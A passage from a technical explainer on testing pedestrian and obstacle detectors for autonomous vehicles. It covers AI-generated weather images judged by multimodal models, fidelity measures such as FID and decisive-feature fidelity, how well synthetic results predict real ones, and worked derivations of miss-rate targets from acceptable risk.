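| Qwen | 94.8% | 85.0% | 53.7 |
| Gemini | 90.2% | 74.4% | 57.8 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 85.8% | 62.5% | 46.5 |
| Flux | 62.6% | 38.1% | 99.9 |
| imgaug (rules) | 26.3% | 1.3% | 201.5 |
| albumentations (rules) | 24.2% | 1.3% | 299.6 |

The jury also judged 40 genuine images of each condition. Its acceptance rate was 100% for night, 99.2% for fog, 93.3% for rain and 91.7% for snow. Some genuine rain is so light that it is barely visible in a photograph. Qwen's edited images had the same acceptance rate as the genuine images for rain (93.3%) and a slightly higher one for snow (92.5%).

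This does not prove that Qwen's snow is as good as real snow. The image editors may produce heavier, more obvious weather than the cameras recorded, and a car has to cope with drizzle as well as downpours. The two tests also differed, because the judges saw each real image alone, with no original for comparison.

Night was the only condition in which even the best edits fell clearly short of genuine images. Qwen and Gemini scored 95.8% at night, but Flux scored only 17.6%, mostly because it made the scenes too dark to see anything. The rule libraries scored 15.8% and 12.5% at night. They did best on fog, at 61.7% and 64.2%, probably because fog mostly lowers contrast.

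The judges often disagreed. On the edited images, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two judges beyond chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.69 for Claude and GPT-4o, 0.45 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.37 for Claude and Gemini. Claude accepted 75.9% of the edits and Gemini accepted 43.8%. At those rates, a kappa of 0.37 means that they gave the same verdict on about two thirds of the images. Nearly all their disagreements must have been edits that Claude accepted and Gemini rejected.

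Yet Gemini accepted 99.4% of the genuine images, more than either of the other judges, so it was probably reacting to traces of editing or to altered content. The four AI editors ranked in the same order whichever judges were counted, but their acceptance rates varied widely. Ruck and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to rank methods, not to measure absolute quality. A tester could use this evidence to choose Qwen over imgaug, but not to claim in a safety case that the images are "95% realistic".

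### Convincing pictures with missing cars

For a perception test, the reasons for rejection matter more than the ranking. Ruck and colleagues had language models sort the judges' written explanations. For imgaug, 97.5% of the sorted explanations complained only of an unrealistic appearance, and none complained only of altered content. For GPT-Image-1 and Qwen it was the other way round: 74.0% and 66.7% complained only that the scene had changed. (Google's editor was an exception among the top three, with 36.2%.)

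In one of Qwen's foggy pictures, a black car and a white van vanished instead of fading into the fog. The judge found the fog itself realistic. The picture is misleading as a test case because both vehicles keep their labels, so a detector that correctly reports neither vehicle is scored as missing two.

Such failures are rare. The judges rejected Qwen's edits in 25 of 480 verdicts, roughly 17 of them for content alone. But even rare failures can distort the measured miss rate, because good detectors miss few pedestrians. If a detector misses 3% of visible pedestrians and the editor erases another 3%, the recorded miss rate is roughly double the true one.

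No human raters took part in the study. Ruck and colleagues cite research in which multimodal models' scores for image edits correlated well with people's, but they accept that this may not hold for weather in street scenes. All four work for Advai, a London company that tests AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in such automatic checks. They don't report whether an editor can produce a specified amount of fog or how any detector behaves on the edited images, both of which a tester would need to know.

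### Measuring the distance from real images

A statistical comparison needs no judge. Ruck and colleagues used CLIP, the model that compares images with text, to turn each image into a list of 768 numbers. For each condition *k*, they computed the mean *μₖ* and the covariance matrix *Σₖ* of these lists over real images, which describe where the real images lie and how widely they spread. The Mahalanobis distance of an edited image *x* from this cloud is

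*dₖ*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μₖ*)ᵀ *Σₖ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μₖ*)]

They then subtracted *d*₀(*x*) from this distance, where *d*₀(*x*) is the same distance measured from all the bad-weather images together. This is meant to cancel what all street scenes have in common, so that the remainder reflects the weather.

Real images not used to fit the clouds had average distances between 0.2 and 3.2 from them. The best edits had distances of 6.3 for snow, 9.1 for rain, 14.5 for fog and 130.3 for night. At night, the best editor's images were 65 times as far away as real images, and the other editors' images were up to 110 times as far.

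The measure itself may be at fault for this result. Flux turned some night scenes almost completely black, and these had distances of only 92 to 142, although all three judges rejected them. Night scenes by Gemini and Qwen with street lamps and visible traffic, which all three judges accepted, had distances of 337 to 406. Real night photographs are dark, so an almost black image resembles them statistically. Some rule-based "rain" images did well for a similar reason. They had the bluish tint of an overcast day but no rain.

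Yin and colleagues' weather edits show the same weakness at night. They also edited street photographs from Cityscapes and compared them with ACDC using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and spread of network features in two sets of images. Lower scores are better. Their images scored 151 for snow, 143 for rain and 137 for fog, better than every earlier synthetic set in the comparison. For night they scored 187, worse than a set made with GANs (154) and the images that Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, generated with an older diffusion method (182). Yin and colleagues suspect that diffusion models are poor at manipulating light.

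It is unclear which reference images these figures are based on, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse the scores. The text describes the reference images as ACDC photographs taken in normal conditions, in which case a foggy image would score well for looking clear. But the results give ACDC's own bad-weather images a distance of exactly zero, which suggests that images were compared within each kind of weather.

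Yin and colleagues also report that diffusion models still garble the faces of people and animals, and they removed images with front-facing subjects from their benchmarks by hand. Developers of a pedestrian test can't exclude such images, since people about to cross a road tend to look at the traffic. Yin and colleagues advise checking any conclusion from their benchmark against real data.

*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, uses a simpler statistical check. It sets the strength of its artificial rain and snow so that two appearance statistics for each fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real weather images. Its documentation states that this leaves open whether the models that cope best with the artificial weather also cope best with real weather.

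### Whether results on generated images predict results on real ones

Loiseau and colleagues tested this for segmentation. They took 40 models trained only on Cityscapes and measured each model's mean IoU on real ACDC images and on various substitutes. For each substitute, they computed the correlation between the models' scores on it and their scores on the real images. A correlation of 1 would mean that the substitute scores line up perfectly with the real ones, and 0 that they are useless for prediction. The table lists these correlations beside FID.

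| Substitute images | Fog: FID | Fog: correlation | Night: FID | Night: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs, unedited | 184.8 | 0.78 | 236.5 | below 0.43 |
| Fog from a standard corruption benchmark | 191.1 | 0.70 | – | – |
| Fog from a physical model | 182.8 | 0.82 | – | – |
| GAN | – | – | 254.2 | 0.83 |
| Diffusion (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 163.3 | 0.77 | 180.2 | 0.85 |

The GAN's night images have a worse FID against real night images than ordinary daytime photographs do, but they predict how models perform at night far better than those photographs and about as well as the diffusion images. In fog, the physical model has a worse FID than the diffusion images but predicts real results better, so a tester who picked a generator by FID would have chosen the wrong one.

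The first row is the most useful because it gives the baseline. Results on clear photographs already predict results in fog with a correlation of 0.78, because models that are good in clear weather tend to be good in light fog too. The diffusion images, at 0.77, therefore added nothing, but a larger diffusion model raised the correlation to 0.89. Any claim that generated images "correlate strongly" with real ones needs this comparison with unedited images.

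Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, ran a similar comparison with generic image corruptions such as noise, blur and artificial frost. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on ACDC, and the paper concludes that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy. For single conditions, which are what a counterfactual test set needs, the picture is much less even:

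| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The artificial snow looks little like real snow to a person, but it has the highest correlation. An overlay of frost predicts results in real fog better than artificial fog does, and a resemblance between frost and fog can hardly explain this. Part of every such correlation probably reflects how good the models are in general. The correlations also depend on which models are tested. Loiseau and colleagues got 0.70 for fog with the same family of corruptions and the same real dataset.

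Even a perfect correlation between miss rates in real and generated fog would leave the real miss rate uncertain. If three detectors miss 10%, 20% and 30% of pedestrians in real fog and 1%, 2% and 3% in generated fog, the correlation is exactly 1, but the rates in generated fog are ten times too low. Correlation studies can therefore support the choice of one detector over another, but to show that a detector misses fewer than 5% of pedestrians in fog, the tester has to compare the error rates themselves.

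### The same output for different reasons

A detector might find the woman in generated fog because the editor left a faint halo around her coat. Real fog leaves no halo, so the detector could miss her on the road although it passed the test. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, look for such cases by comparing which parts of a real image and of its synthetic counterpart the component's output depends on. Their measure, decisive-feature fidelity (DFF), takes four steps:

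1. Pair a real image with a synthetic one that shows the same scene from the same viewpoint.
2. For each image *x*, search for a slightly altered image *x*′ that shifts the component's output by a fixed amount. The search minimises (*s*(*x*′) − *s*\*)² + *w* · mean|*x*′ − *x*| + *λ* · *TV*(*x*′). Here *s* summarises the output as one number, *s*\* is its target value, the second term keeps the change small and the third keeps the image smooth.
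3. Record how much each pixel had to change. This gives a decisive map *M*, with high values where the output is most sensitive.
4. Average both maps down to a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and take the mean squared difference between them:

DFF = (1/256) · Σ [*M*(real) − *M*(synthetic)]²

Despite the name, a lower DFF means higher fidelity. In a toy case with two cells, "road" and "sky", let the real map be (0.04, 0) and the synthetic map (0, 0.04). The steering angle may be the same for both images, but DFF is (0.04² + 0.04²)/2 = 0.0016 instead of 0, because the output depended on the road in the real image and on the sky in the synthetic one.

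The images come from KITTI, a collection of real drives, and Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates some of them in simulation with the same camera path. In an earlier paper, *C-DFF* (October 2026), Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues compared 2,126 such pairs directly, using three fixed systems: a network that predicts the steering angle, and the two parts of the YOLOP network that mark the drivable area and the lane lines. To make the maps easier to interpret, they labelled each grid cell with what it shows and averaged the map over each kind of object. In the simulated images, the steering network depended more on terrain, walls and sky, and less on traffic signs, trucks and buildings. An engineer could start by checking how the simulator draws those things.

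The steering result is somewhat suspect. The search in step 2 is supposed to shift the output by 0.1, but in a sample of 50 steering runs, the typical run missed its target by 0.40. For the two YOLOP parts, the typical error was below 0.01.

In the November paper, Safaei and colleagues turned to generated images. They trained ten versions of a diffusion model to produce simulation-style counterparts of real frames, and tested the same three systems on 96 pairs per generator, for 2,880 comparisons in all. If matching outputs implied matching evidence, the rank correlation between output agreement and DFF would be strongly negative. It was +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. On two scenes that the generators had not seen in training, all three correlations were close to zero.

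In 426 of the 2,880 comparisons (14.8%), the generated image ranked well on appearance and output but badly on evidence. That is only slightly more than the 13.5% or so expected if the rankings were unrelated.

The outputs also often disagreed. The drivable areas that the system marked on a generated image and on the corresponding real image had an average IoU of only 0.45. Comparing outputs would have given a tester good reason to reject these generators before considering evidence.

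Safaei and colleagues tested whether DFF responds when a system relies on the wrong thing. They trained one copy of the steering network to follow a small patch in the corner of the image, whose brightness indicated the correct angle, and another copy to keep following the road. On 60 new frames, both copies agreed with the original network's output equally well. DFF was 2.1 times as high for the copy that followed the patch, and its decisive maps concentrated on the patch. This is good evidence that DFF responds to such reliance in the steering network, but a similar experiment with the two parts of YOLOP did not work.

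Safaei and colleagues found that DFF can depend heavily on how influential pixels are identified. When they replaced the search in step 2 with a different standard method, the two versions of DFF agreed well for the drivable area (rank correlation 0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) and lane lines (0.11). DFF therefore can't rank one generator above another for those two systems. The group's first paper on the measure, *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025), reported that tuning a generator with DFF improved its fidelity. In the November experiments, the group found no significant improvement, though they tuned the generators differently and the experiments were too small to rule out a modest one.

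They conclude that a high DFF can be a reason to reject or investigate synthetic evidence, while a low DFF removes only one kind of doubt and does not show that the component is safe. DFF is also limited because it requires matched pairs, which cannot be obtained for generated fog. A real foggy photograph of the same street, taken on another day, would show different people and cars, and those differences would also affect DFF.

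### Checking a generator against a small set of real images

Error rates and failure cases are easier to compare, because they do not need matched pairs. A tester who wants to use generated fog could proceed as follows:

1. Record real images in fog of known visibility, within the ODD and on many separate drives, and have people label the pedestrians. Keep these images away from whoever tunes the generator.
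2. Take clear images from the same routes and add fog of the same visibility. Choose them so that the pedestrians' distances, sizes and degrees of occlusion are similar to those in the real set.
3. Write down what disagreement would disqualify the generator, before running any detector.
4. Run the detector on the real fog, the generated fog and the clear originals, with the same confidence cut-off and matching rules throughout. Add two or three other detectors if possible.
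5. Compare the miss rates, overall and by distance. Then look at every missed pedestrian in both sets and record the apparent reason.

An invented example shows why the overall rate is not enough:

| | Real fog: people | Real fog: missed | Generated fog: people | Generated fog: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 150 | 6 (4%) | 150 | 24 (16%) |
| Far | 150 | 45 (30%) | 150 | 27 (18%) |
| All | 300 | 51 (17%) | 300 | 51 (17%) |

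The totals agree, but the generated fog makes near pedestrians too hard to detect and far ones too easy. A haze of equal thickness everywhere would have this effect. One judge in the jury study made the same complaint about albumentations, whose fog faded the foreground about as much as the distant buildings. With these numbers, the 12-point difference among near pedestrians has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 19 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

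Any of the following should disqualify the generator for measuring miss rates in that condition:

- The miss rate in generated fog is lower than in real fog by more than the limit set in advance, overall or at any distance that matters for braking. This is the dangerous direction, because the detector would look safer than it is.
- The detector fails for different reasons, for instance on halos or smeared faces in the generated images and on low contrast in the real ones.
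- The editor has erased or garbled more than a small, stated share of the pedestrians.
- Scores on the generated images predict the detectors' order in real fog no better than scores on the clear originals.

A generator that makes fog too hard is less dangerous, but it can lead engineers to work on a weakness the detector does not have. Its images may still be useful for finding problems if someone confirms each problem on real data.

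A small real set can reveal only large disagreements. With 300 people on each side and miss rates near 17%, the 95% interval for the difference is about 6 points either way, even if every person counts as an independent observation. That can support a limit of 10 points but not one of 5, because the whole interval has to lie within the limit. Finding no significant difference is therefore not enough.

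Where real fog recordings exist, the tester can use them to check the generator, then generate the scenes they lack, such as the same pedestrian with and without fog, or fog combined with darkness and a parked van. The tester should trust the generator less the further a scene is from the conditions checked. The correlations for snow and fog differ so much that success with one is weak evidence of success with the other, and a generator that handles fog by day may fail at night. The check also applies to only one detector and one version of the generator, so the tester has to repeat it when either changes.

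## How is a pass threshold derived from an acceptable level of risk?

Suppose the generated fog has passed its checks, and the pedestrian detector finds 99% of the people in it. Whether the car is safe also depends on how often pedestrians enter its path and how often a miss causes harm. In a city where a pedestrian enters the car's path every two hours and one miss in ten causes harm, the detector would cause one harmful event every 2,000 hours. On a motorway where a pedestrian enters the car's path once every 1,000 hours and the same share of misses causes harm, it would cause one every million hours.

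The risk at a 99% detection rate also depends on how the misses are distributed. A detector that misses one frame in a hundred at random will hardly ever delay braking. A detector that finds 99 out of 100 people in every frame but never finds the hundredth has the same score, and the car may hit that person.

Engineers derive a meaningful pass threshold from the vehicle's acceptance criterion. The threshold is a performance target, which limits the component's errors. Patel and Jung (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that ISO 21448 uses the term "performance target" without defining it.

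### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An encounter is an occasion when the car must respond to a pedestrian, and a miss is an encounter in which the detector fails to report the pedestrian in time for the car to stop.

1. The acceptance criterion allows one harmful event from missed pedestrians per million hours of driving.
2. The car has 0.5 encounters an hour, or 500,000 in a million hours.
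3. One miss in ten causes harm. In the other nine, the pedestrian steps back or the car happens to pass clear.
4. If *p* is the probability of a miss per encounter, then 0.5 × *p* × 0.1 must not exceed 0.000001. The limit on *p* is therefore 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000 encounters.

At that limit, the detector misses ten people in a million hours, and one of them is harmed. Each input needs its own evidence, because an error in any of them makes the limit wrong. For example, if one miss in five causes harm, rather than one in ten, the limit halves.

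The next step divides the limit between weather conditions. By the law of total probability, the overall miss rate is the sum of the miss rates in each condition, weighted by how often encounters happen in that condition:

*P*(miss) = Σ *P*(miss | condition) × *P*(condition)

| Condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.00001 | 0.000009 |
| Rain | 8% | 0.00005 | 0.000004 |
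| Fog | 2% | 0.00035 | 0.000007 |
| All | 100% | | 0.000020 |

These rates exactly meet the limit. Fog accounts for 2% of encounters but 35% of misses. If fog doubles to 4% of encounters and clear weather falls to 88%, the contributions become 0.0000088, 0.000004 and 0.000014. Their sum is 0.0000268, about a third over the limit, although the detector is the same. To comply, its miss rate in fog would have to fall to 0.00018, or the ODD would have to exclude some of the fog. A company that moves its cars to a foggier region has to redo this calculation.

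Each condition's weight is its share of encounters on the road. Half the images in a counterfactual test set may show fog, so the miss rate over the whole set is not a direct estimate of the miss rate on the road. Weather records alone don't supply the weights, because fewer people walk in fog.

The share of misses that cause harm can also depend on the weather. If one in five misses causes harm in fog and one in ten does otherwise, the rates in the table give 1.35 harmful events per million hours instead of one.

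The same limit can be split across conditions in many ways, and some are hard to defend. A detector that missed no one in clear weather could miss 0.0008 of people in fog, more than twice the rate in the table, and still meet the limit. People who walk in fog would then bear nearly all the risk. Setting a separate limit for each condition prevents this.

### From encounters to frames

The miss rates above concern whole encounters, whereas a detector produces an output for every frame. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, connect the two with a template for the part of a safety case that lies between the vehicle and its perception component. It starts from a limit on crashes caused by perception errors and divides it in three stages:

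1. By hazard. Each hazard combines a driving situation with a sequence of errors that would be dangerous in it. Its crash probability is *P*(situation) × *P*(error sequence | situation) × *P*(crash | both). Part of the limit stays in reserve for hazards that nobody listed.
2. By condition, using the law of total probability as in the example.
3. By frame. A formula links the probability of the dangerous sequence to the miss rate per frame.

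When engineers retrain the detector, only the numbers at the third stage need new tests.

Salay and colleagues worked through one hazard, a stopped car ahead, with a LiDAR detector called PointPillars that processes ten frames a second. The automated car drives at up to 40 km/h. Its tracking software remembers the stopped car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. Braking must then lapse for about five more frames before a crash becomes unavoidable. A dangerous sequence therefore contains at least 14 misses, out of at most 55 frames during the approach. If misses in different frames are independent and each has probability *p*, then

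*P*(at least 14 misses) = Σ C(55, *l*) · *p*ˡ · (1 − *p*)⁵⁵⁻ˡ, summed over *l* from 14 to 55,

where C(55, *l*) is the number of ways to choose *l* frames from 55. They applied this to uncrowded scenes and to crowded ones, with more than ten objects within 40 metres:

| | Uncrowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on that rate, with 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
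| Probability of a dangerous sequence at the upper limit | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Largest plausible share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution | 0.0000112 | 0.0000886 |

The total is about 0.0001 per approach, and crowded scenes account for 89% of it, even though the detector missed slightly fewer frames in them than elsewhere. Their share is large because there are only 67 crowded frames, which leaves a wide margin of uncertainty in the miss rate. At the measured miss rate of 4.5%, the formula gives about one dangerous sequence in ten million approaches. The sensible next step in this case is to collect more crowded scenes, since retraining the detector on crowds might achieve nothing.

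Salay and colleagues do not compare their result with an acceptance criterion, but their inputs are enough to do so. They assume one approach every 500 metres, or 80 an hour at a steady 40 km/h, so the bound permits up to one crash in about 125 hours. The bound is deliberately pessimistic because they assume a stopped car at every junction and count every sequence with 14 misses as a crash. By the same formula, an upper limit of 3.8% on missed frames would bring the bound down to one crash in a million hours.

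A modest improvement produces such a large gain because the formula assumes that misses in different frames are independent. If the detector instead missed the same 3.8% of stopped cars in every frame, the autonomous car would crash about three times an hour. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual-looking car, once missed, will probably be missed again, and that such cars need a different formula. If the detector never finds one stopped car in 10,000 because of its type, those misses alone add as much risk as Salay and colleagues' entire bound. Fog causes the same problem, because fog that hides a pedestrian in one frame is still there in the next.

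Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, avoid the assumption. In their simplified example, a car drives at constant speed along a straight lane and brakes for stationary objects. If there is fewer than one object per 100 kilometres, and the car fails to brake in time for fewer than one in 1,000 of them, it has fewer than one collision per 100,000 kilometres.

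A collision requires the detector to fail in every frame recorded while braking would still help. The probability of this cannot exceed the miss rate in the frame where the detector is most reliable. Suppose the miss rates in four successive frames are 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.1%. The detector then fails in all four at most 0.1% of the time, even if the misses are related. If the misses are independent, it fails in all four one time in 20 million. Misses in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the true probability is probably higher than that. An engineer should therefore use 0.1% to argue that the car is safe, but can use one in 20 million to argue that it is unsafe.

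Testers can use the detector's miss rate on foggy images of people just beyond the car's stopping distance (about 21 metres at 50 km/h) as an upper limit on its miss rate per encounter, provided that a single detection is enough to start the brakes.

Software often requires more than one detection before it brakes, to avoid reacting to false alarms. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives targets for a camera that warns pilots of "no entry" signs while they taxi. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots also look out for the signs. Aviation guidance allows one minor failure in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety assessment allotted 0.0004 failures per flight to missed signs. Pai halves this to 0.0002 per sign because an average flight passes two signs. The camera has 12 images in which to detect each sign.

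The permitted miss rate per image then depends on how many detections the software requires. If misses are independent, the same safety objective allows the network to miss a sign in 49% of images when one detection in 12 images is enough, but in only about 12% when six are required.

### Requirements from braking distance

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, take a different route, without any figure for risk. The group, from the University of York and Bosch, starts from the rule that the car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. From this it derives three requirements for the detector:

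- It must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing when the car is 50 metres away.
- It must not miss any of them in more than one frame out of five.
- It must place each of them within 50 centimetres of their true position.

The 50 metres is meant to let a car travelling at 60 km/h brake comfortably, slowing by 20 km/h each second. Braking at that rate takes three seconds and covers 25 metres, which leaves 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds, for detection and reaction. The one-in-five rule allows for the car's limited computing power and for downstream software that ignores single-frame gaps.

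Engineers can understand and test such requirements before anyone knows how often the car will meet pedestrians. Under the one-in-five rule, a detector that misses everyone in every fifth frame is right 80% of the time and passes, while one that is right 99% of the time fails if all its misses are of the same child. But nobody derived the rule from a level of risk, so meeting it does not establish how many people the car would hit.

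Gauerhof and colleagues trained a detector and measured its log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over several confidence cut-offs. It was 29.03% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 46.78% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. They could not check the one-in-five rule because they had no software to track each person across frames.

### Which errors count

The harm a miss can do depends on how long it lasts and how far away the person is. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, the car travels 1.4 metres per frame. If the detector loses a pedestrian at 30 metres, the car can still stop in time after six missed frames, but not after seven. At 70 km/h, the car needs about 37 metres to stop, so if the detector loses the pedestrian at 30 metres, the car can't stop in time unless it has already begun to brake. Someone still on the pavement can matter as much as someone in the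 road. A person three metres from the car's path, walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second, will reach it in two seconds. At 50 km/h, the car covers 28 metres in that time.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, set separate limits for different distances. They multiplied four probabilities: that an error occurs, that the traffic situation makes it dangerous, that the car cannot then avoid a collision, and that the collision does harm of a given severity. To estimate how often an error is dangerous, they used recorded motorway traffic to simulate cars that overlooked the vehicle ahead for one second. They then divided a total risk of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, taken from US accident statistics, among distance bands to minimise the test driving needed. The table shows five of their eight bands.

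| Distance to the vehicle ahead | Permitted misses per hour | Equivalent to one miss in |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25 m | 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 197,000 hours |
| 25–50 m | 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ | 170,000 hours |
| 50–75 m | 2.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 38,000 hours |
| 100–125 m | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,800 hours |
| 175–200 m | 1.56 × 10⁻³ | 640 hours |

The limit for the furthest band is about 300 times as lenient as that for the nearest. Yu and colleagues assume that planning and braking add negligible risk, and they leave out false alarms. They also derive a limit on position errors by accepting collisions at a speed difference of up to 50 km/h, which gives 17 metres for a car at 130 km/h approaching one at 80 km/h. Accepting collisions at up to 50 km/h would be far too lax for a pedestrian.

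Their final check compares rates in different units, which is an easy mistake to make. They report 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ missed objects per frame and conclude that this meets the limit of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. At ten frames a second, the measured rate is about five misses an hour, while the limit allows one in 170,000 hours. Missing an object in one frame also differs from overlooking it for a full second, so even the converted rate doesn't show whether the system meets the limit. A target has to specify its unit, whether frames, encounters or hours, and the test has to use the same one.

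Distance alone is a crude guide to which perception errors affect safety, because a nearby car driving away may be harmless while a distant one approaching fast is not. *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation* (Topan, Leung and colleagues, 2022) computes the region in which errors can affect safety, called a perception zone. A zone is complete if it contains every safety-critical obstacle, and sound if it contains no others. Completeness is essential, whereas a lack of soundness only makes the test stricter than necessary.

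The calculation starts from all the arrangements in which two vehicles touch and works backwards in time. This gives every combination of relative position, heading and speeds from which some choice of steering and acceleration could lead to a collision before the car has stopped. A computer does this once and stores the results, so looking up a particular obstacle is quick. In an example about false alarms, the detector must not report a non-existent vehicle that could make the car brake harder than 3.5 metres per second squared after a half-second delay. On recorded drives, the computed zone included a dangerous false alarm and left out a harmless one, while a fixed circle around the car did the opposite.

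The zone ignores kerbs and barriers, so it includes some vehicles that could never reach the car. For a pedestrian test, engineers would have to replace the vehicle model with a pedestrian model, because a person on foot can change direction almost at once. With a suitable zone, a tester could count only the misses inside it, using the same zone for the clear and foggy versions of each scene.

A limit on misses also needs a limit on false alarms, because a detector can meet either one by neglecting the other. Patel and Jung studied a LiDAR detector that discards detections whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the car's planning software. Their target limited the share of wrong detections among those passed on. Some thresholds chosen under one condition still met the target under another, but only by also discarding most of the correct detections.

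Limits can differ between driving scenarios too. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines how much sensor noise driving models can tolerate, and finds that a single limit for all six scenarios was stricter than necessary in four of them. It leaves open how to derive the permitted rate of severe failures from the level of risk that society accepts.

### Redundant channels on a freight train

If a single detector cannot meet its target, engineers can combine several. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, analyse a driverless freight train whose obstacle detection may miss an obstacle at most once in ten million hours. This tolerable hazard rate, 10⁻⁷ per hour, corresponds to the second-strictest of four safety integrity levels. They consider this rate strict enough because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer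 people than one with a passenger train.

They assume that each detection channel overlooks 4% of obstacles, and that the train meets an obstacle or degraded camera images twice a day. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. A module has two channels with separate cameras, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. It overlooks an obstacle only if both channels do, with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
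2. One module alone would therefore fail 2/24 × 0.0016 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour, far above the limit. (The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, about half of what its own inputs imply, but this does not affect the final result.)
3. The train has three such modules and brakes unless all three report a clear track. The combined rate is 2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about 300 times better than required.

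In effect, the calculation multiplies six error rates of 4%, which is valid only if the channels fail independently, but fog can affect every camera at once. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that the sensors will detect such conditions, for instance because successive images show no recognisable shapes, and that the train will then stop. Thinner fog could hide a distant obstacle and leave nearby objects visible, so it might not trigger this check. If it made all six channels miss the same one obstacle in 1,000, the hazard rate would be 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 800 times the limit. To stay within the limit, such joint failures must affect no more than about one obstacle in 830,000.

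One proposed test for independence compares which pixels each channel relied on. A counterfactual test set checks independence more directly, because all the channels can process the same scenes with and without fog. Suppose two channels each miss 10% of obstacles in fog. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same obstacle about 1% of the time. If both miss it 8% of the time, the second channel adds little protection in fog, however well it performs in clear weather.

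The conclusion covers only trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a longer report from the same project, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) judge that trustworthy assurance was not yet possible for driverless high-speed passenger trains on open railways, because obstacle detection was reliable enough only up to 120 km/h.

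### Absolute and relative thresholds

The targets so far are absolute. The detector in the worked example may miss at most 0.035% of pedestrians in fog, regardless of how it performs in clear weather or how other detectors perform. An absolute target connects a test result to harm, and a detector cannot pass by being equally poor in all conditions. But setting one requires figures for exposure and harm that a developer may not have, and the target is often so low that testing against it takes a very large amount of data. A simulator that makes every scene slightly too difficult can also cause a good detector to fail.

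Absolute limits can also leave the total risk without a limit. The *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that ISO 26262 implies the same risk limit for each hazard, however many hazards there are. A car with 20 hazards, each causing one harmful event per million hours, would cause 20 harmful events per million hours.

A relative threshold can limit how far performance drops between the source input and its changed version. For example, a tester might require that fog add no more than one percentage point to the miss rate. This suits paired tests because errors that affect both inputs equally cancel out. It requires no accident statistics, and testers can quickly see whether a new version of the detector has become more sensitive to fog.

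A small drop can be dangerous and a large one harmless. In the worked example, one extra percentage point in fog would add 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 misses per encounter, ten times the limit for all weather together. A detector that misses 20% of people in both versions has no drop. The rule can also penalise improvement. If an updated detector misses 1% of people in clear weather instead of 2%, and still misses 6.5% in fog, the drop grows from 4.5 percentage points to 5.5.

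Another relative threshold compares the automated car with human drivers. Yu and colleagues quote a German government commission that would license automated driving only if it was expected to cause less harm than human driving. Engineers call this a positive risk balance. It is easy to explain to the public, and accident statistics provide a starting point. According to the safety integrity framework, the comparison also holds however long the system is switched on, because the benchmark is what human drivers would have done in the same period.

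The threshold depends heavily on which drivers and roads are used for comparison. Yu and colleagues cite 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour from US data and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ from German motorways. In the worked example, the US rate would permit 1.4 misses in 100,000 encounters and the German rate 0.3. A car that is safer on average may also shift risk onto some groups, for example by being more dangerous to children. And because a driver who sees poorly in fog can slow down, a camera that only matches human eyesight is not enough if the car keeps its speed.

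The absolute target should take precedence when deciding whether to release a car, because only it limits the number of people harmed. A permitted drop is useful during development, and engineers can derive it from the absolute target instead of picking a round number. In the worked example, the miss rate may rise from 0.00001 in clear weather to 0.00035 in fog, so the permitted drop is 0.034 percentage points.

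## How much test data is needed to show that a target is met?

In the previous section's worked example, the pedestrian detector may miss at most 0.00035 of people in fog. Suppose a tester runs it on 1,000 foggy cases and it finds everyone. A detector exactly at the limit would do that 70% of the time. One with three times the permitted miss rate would still do it 35% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the detector meets its target.

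### The zero-failure bound

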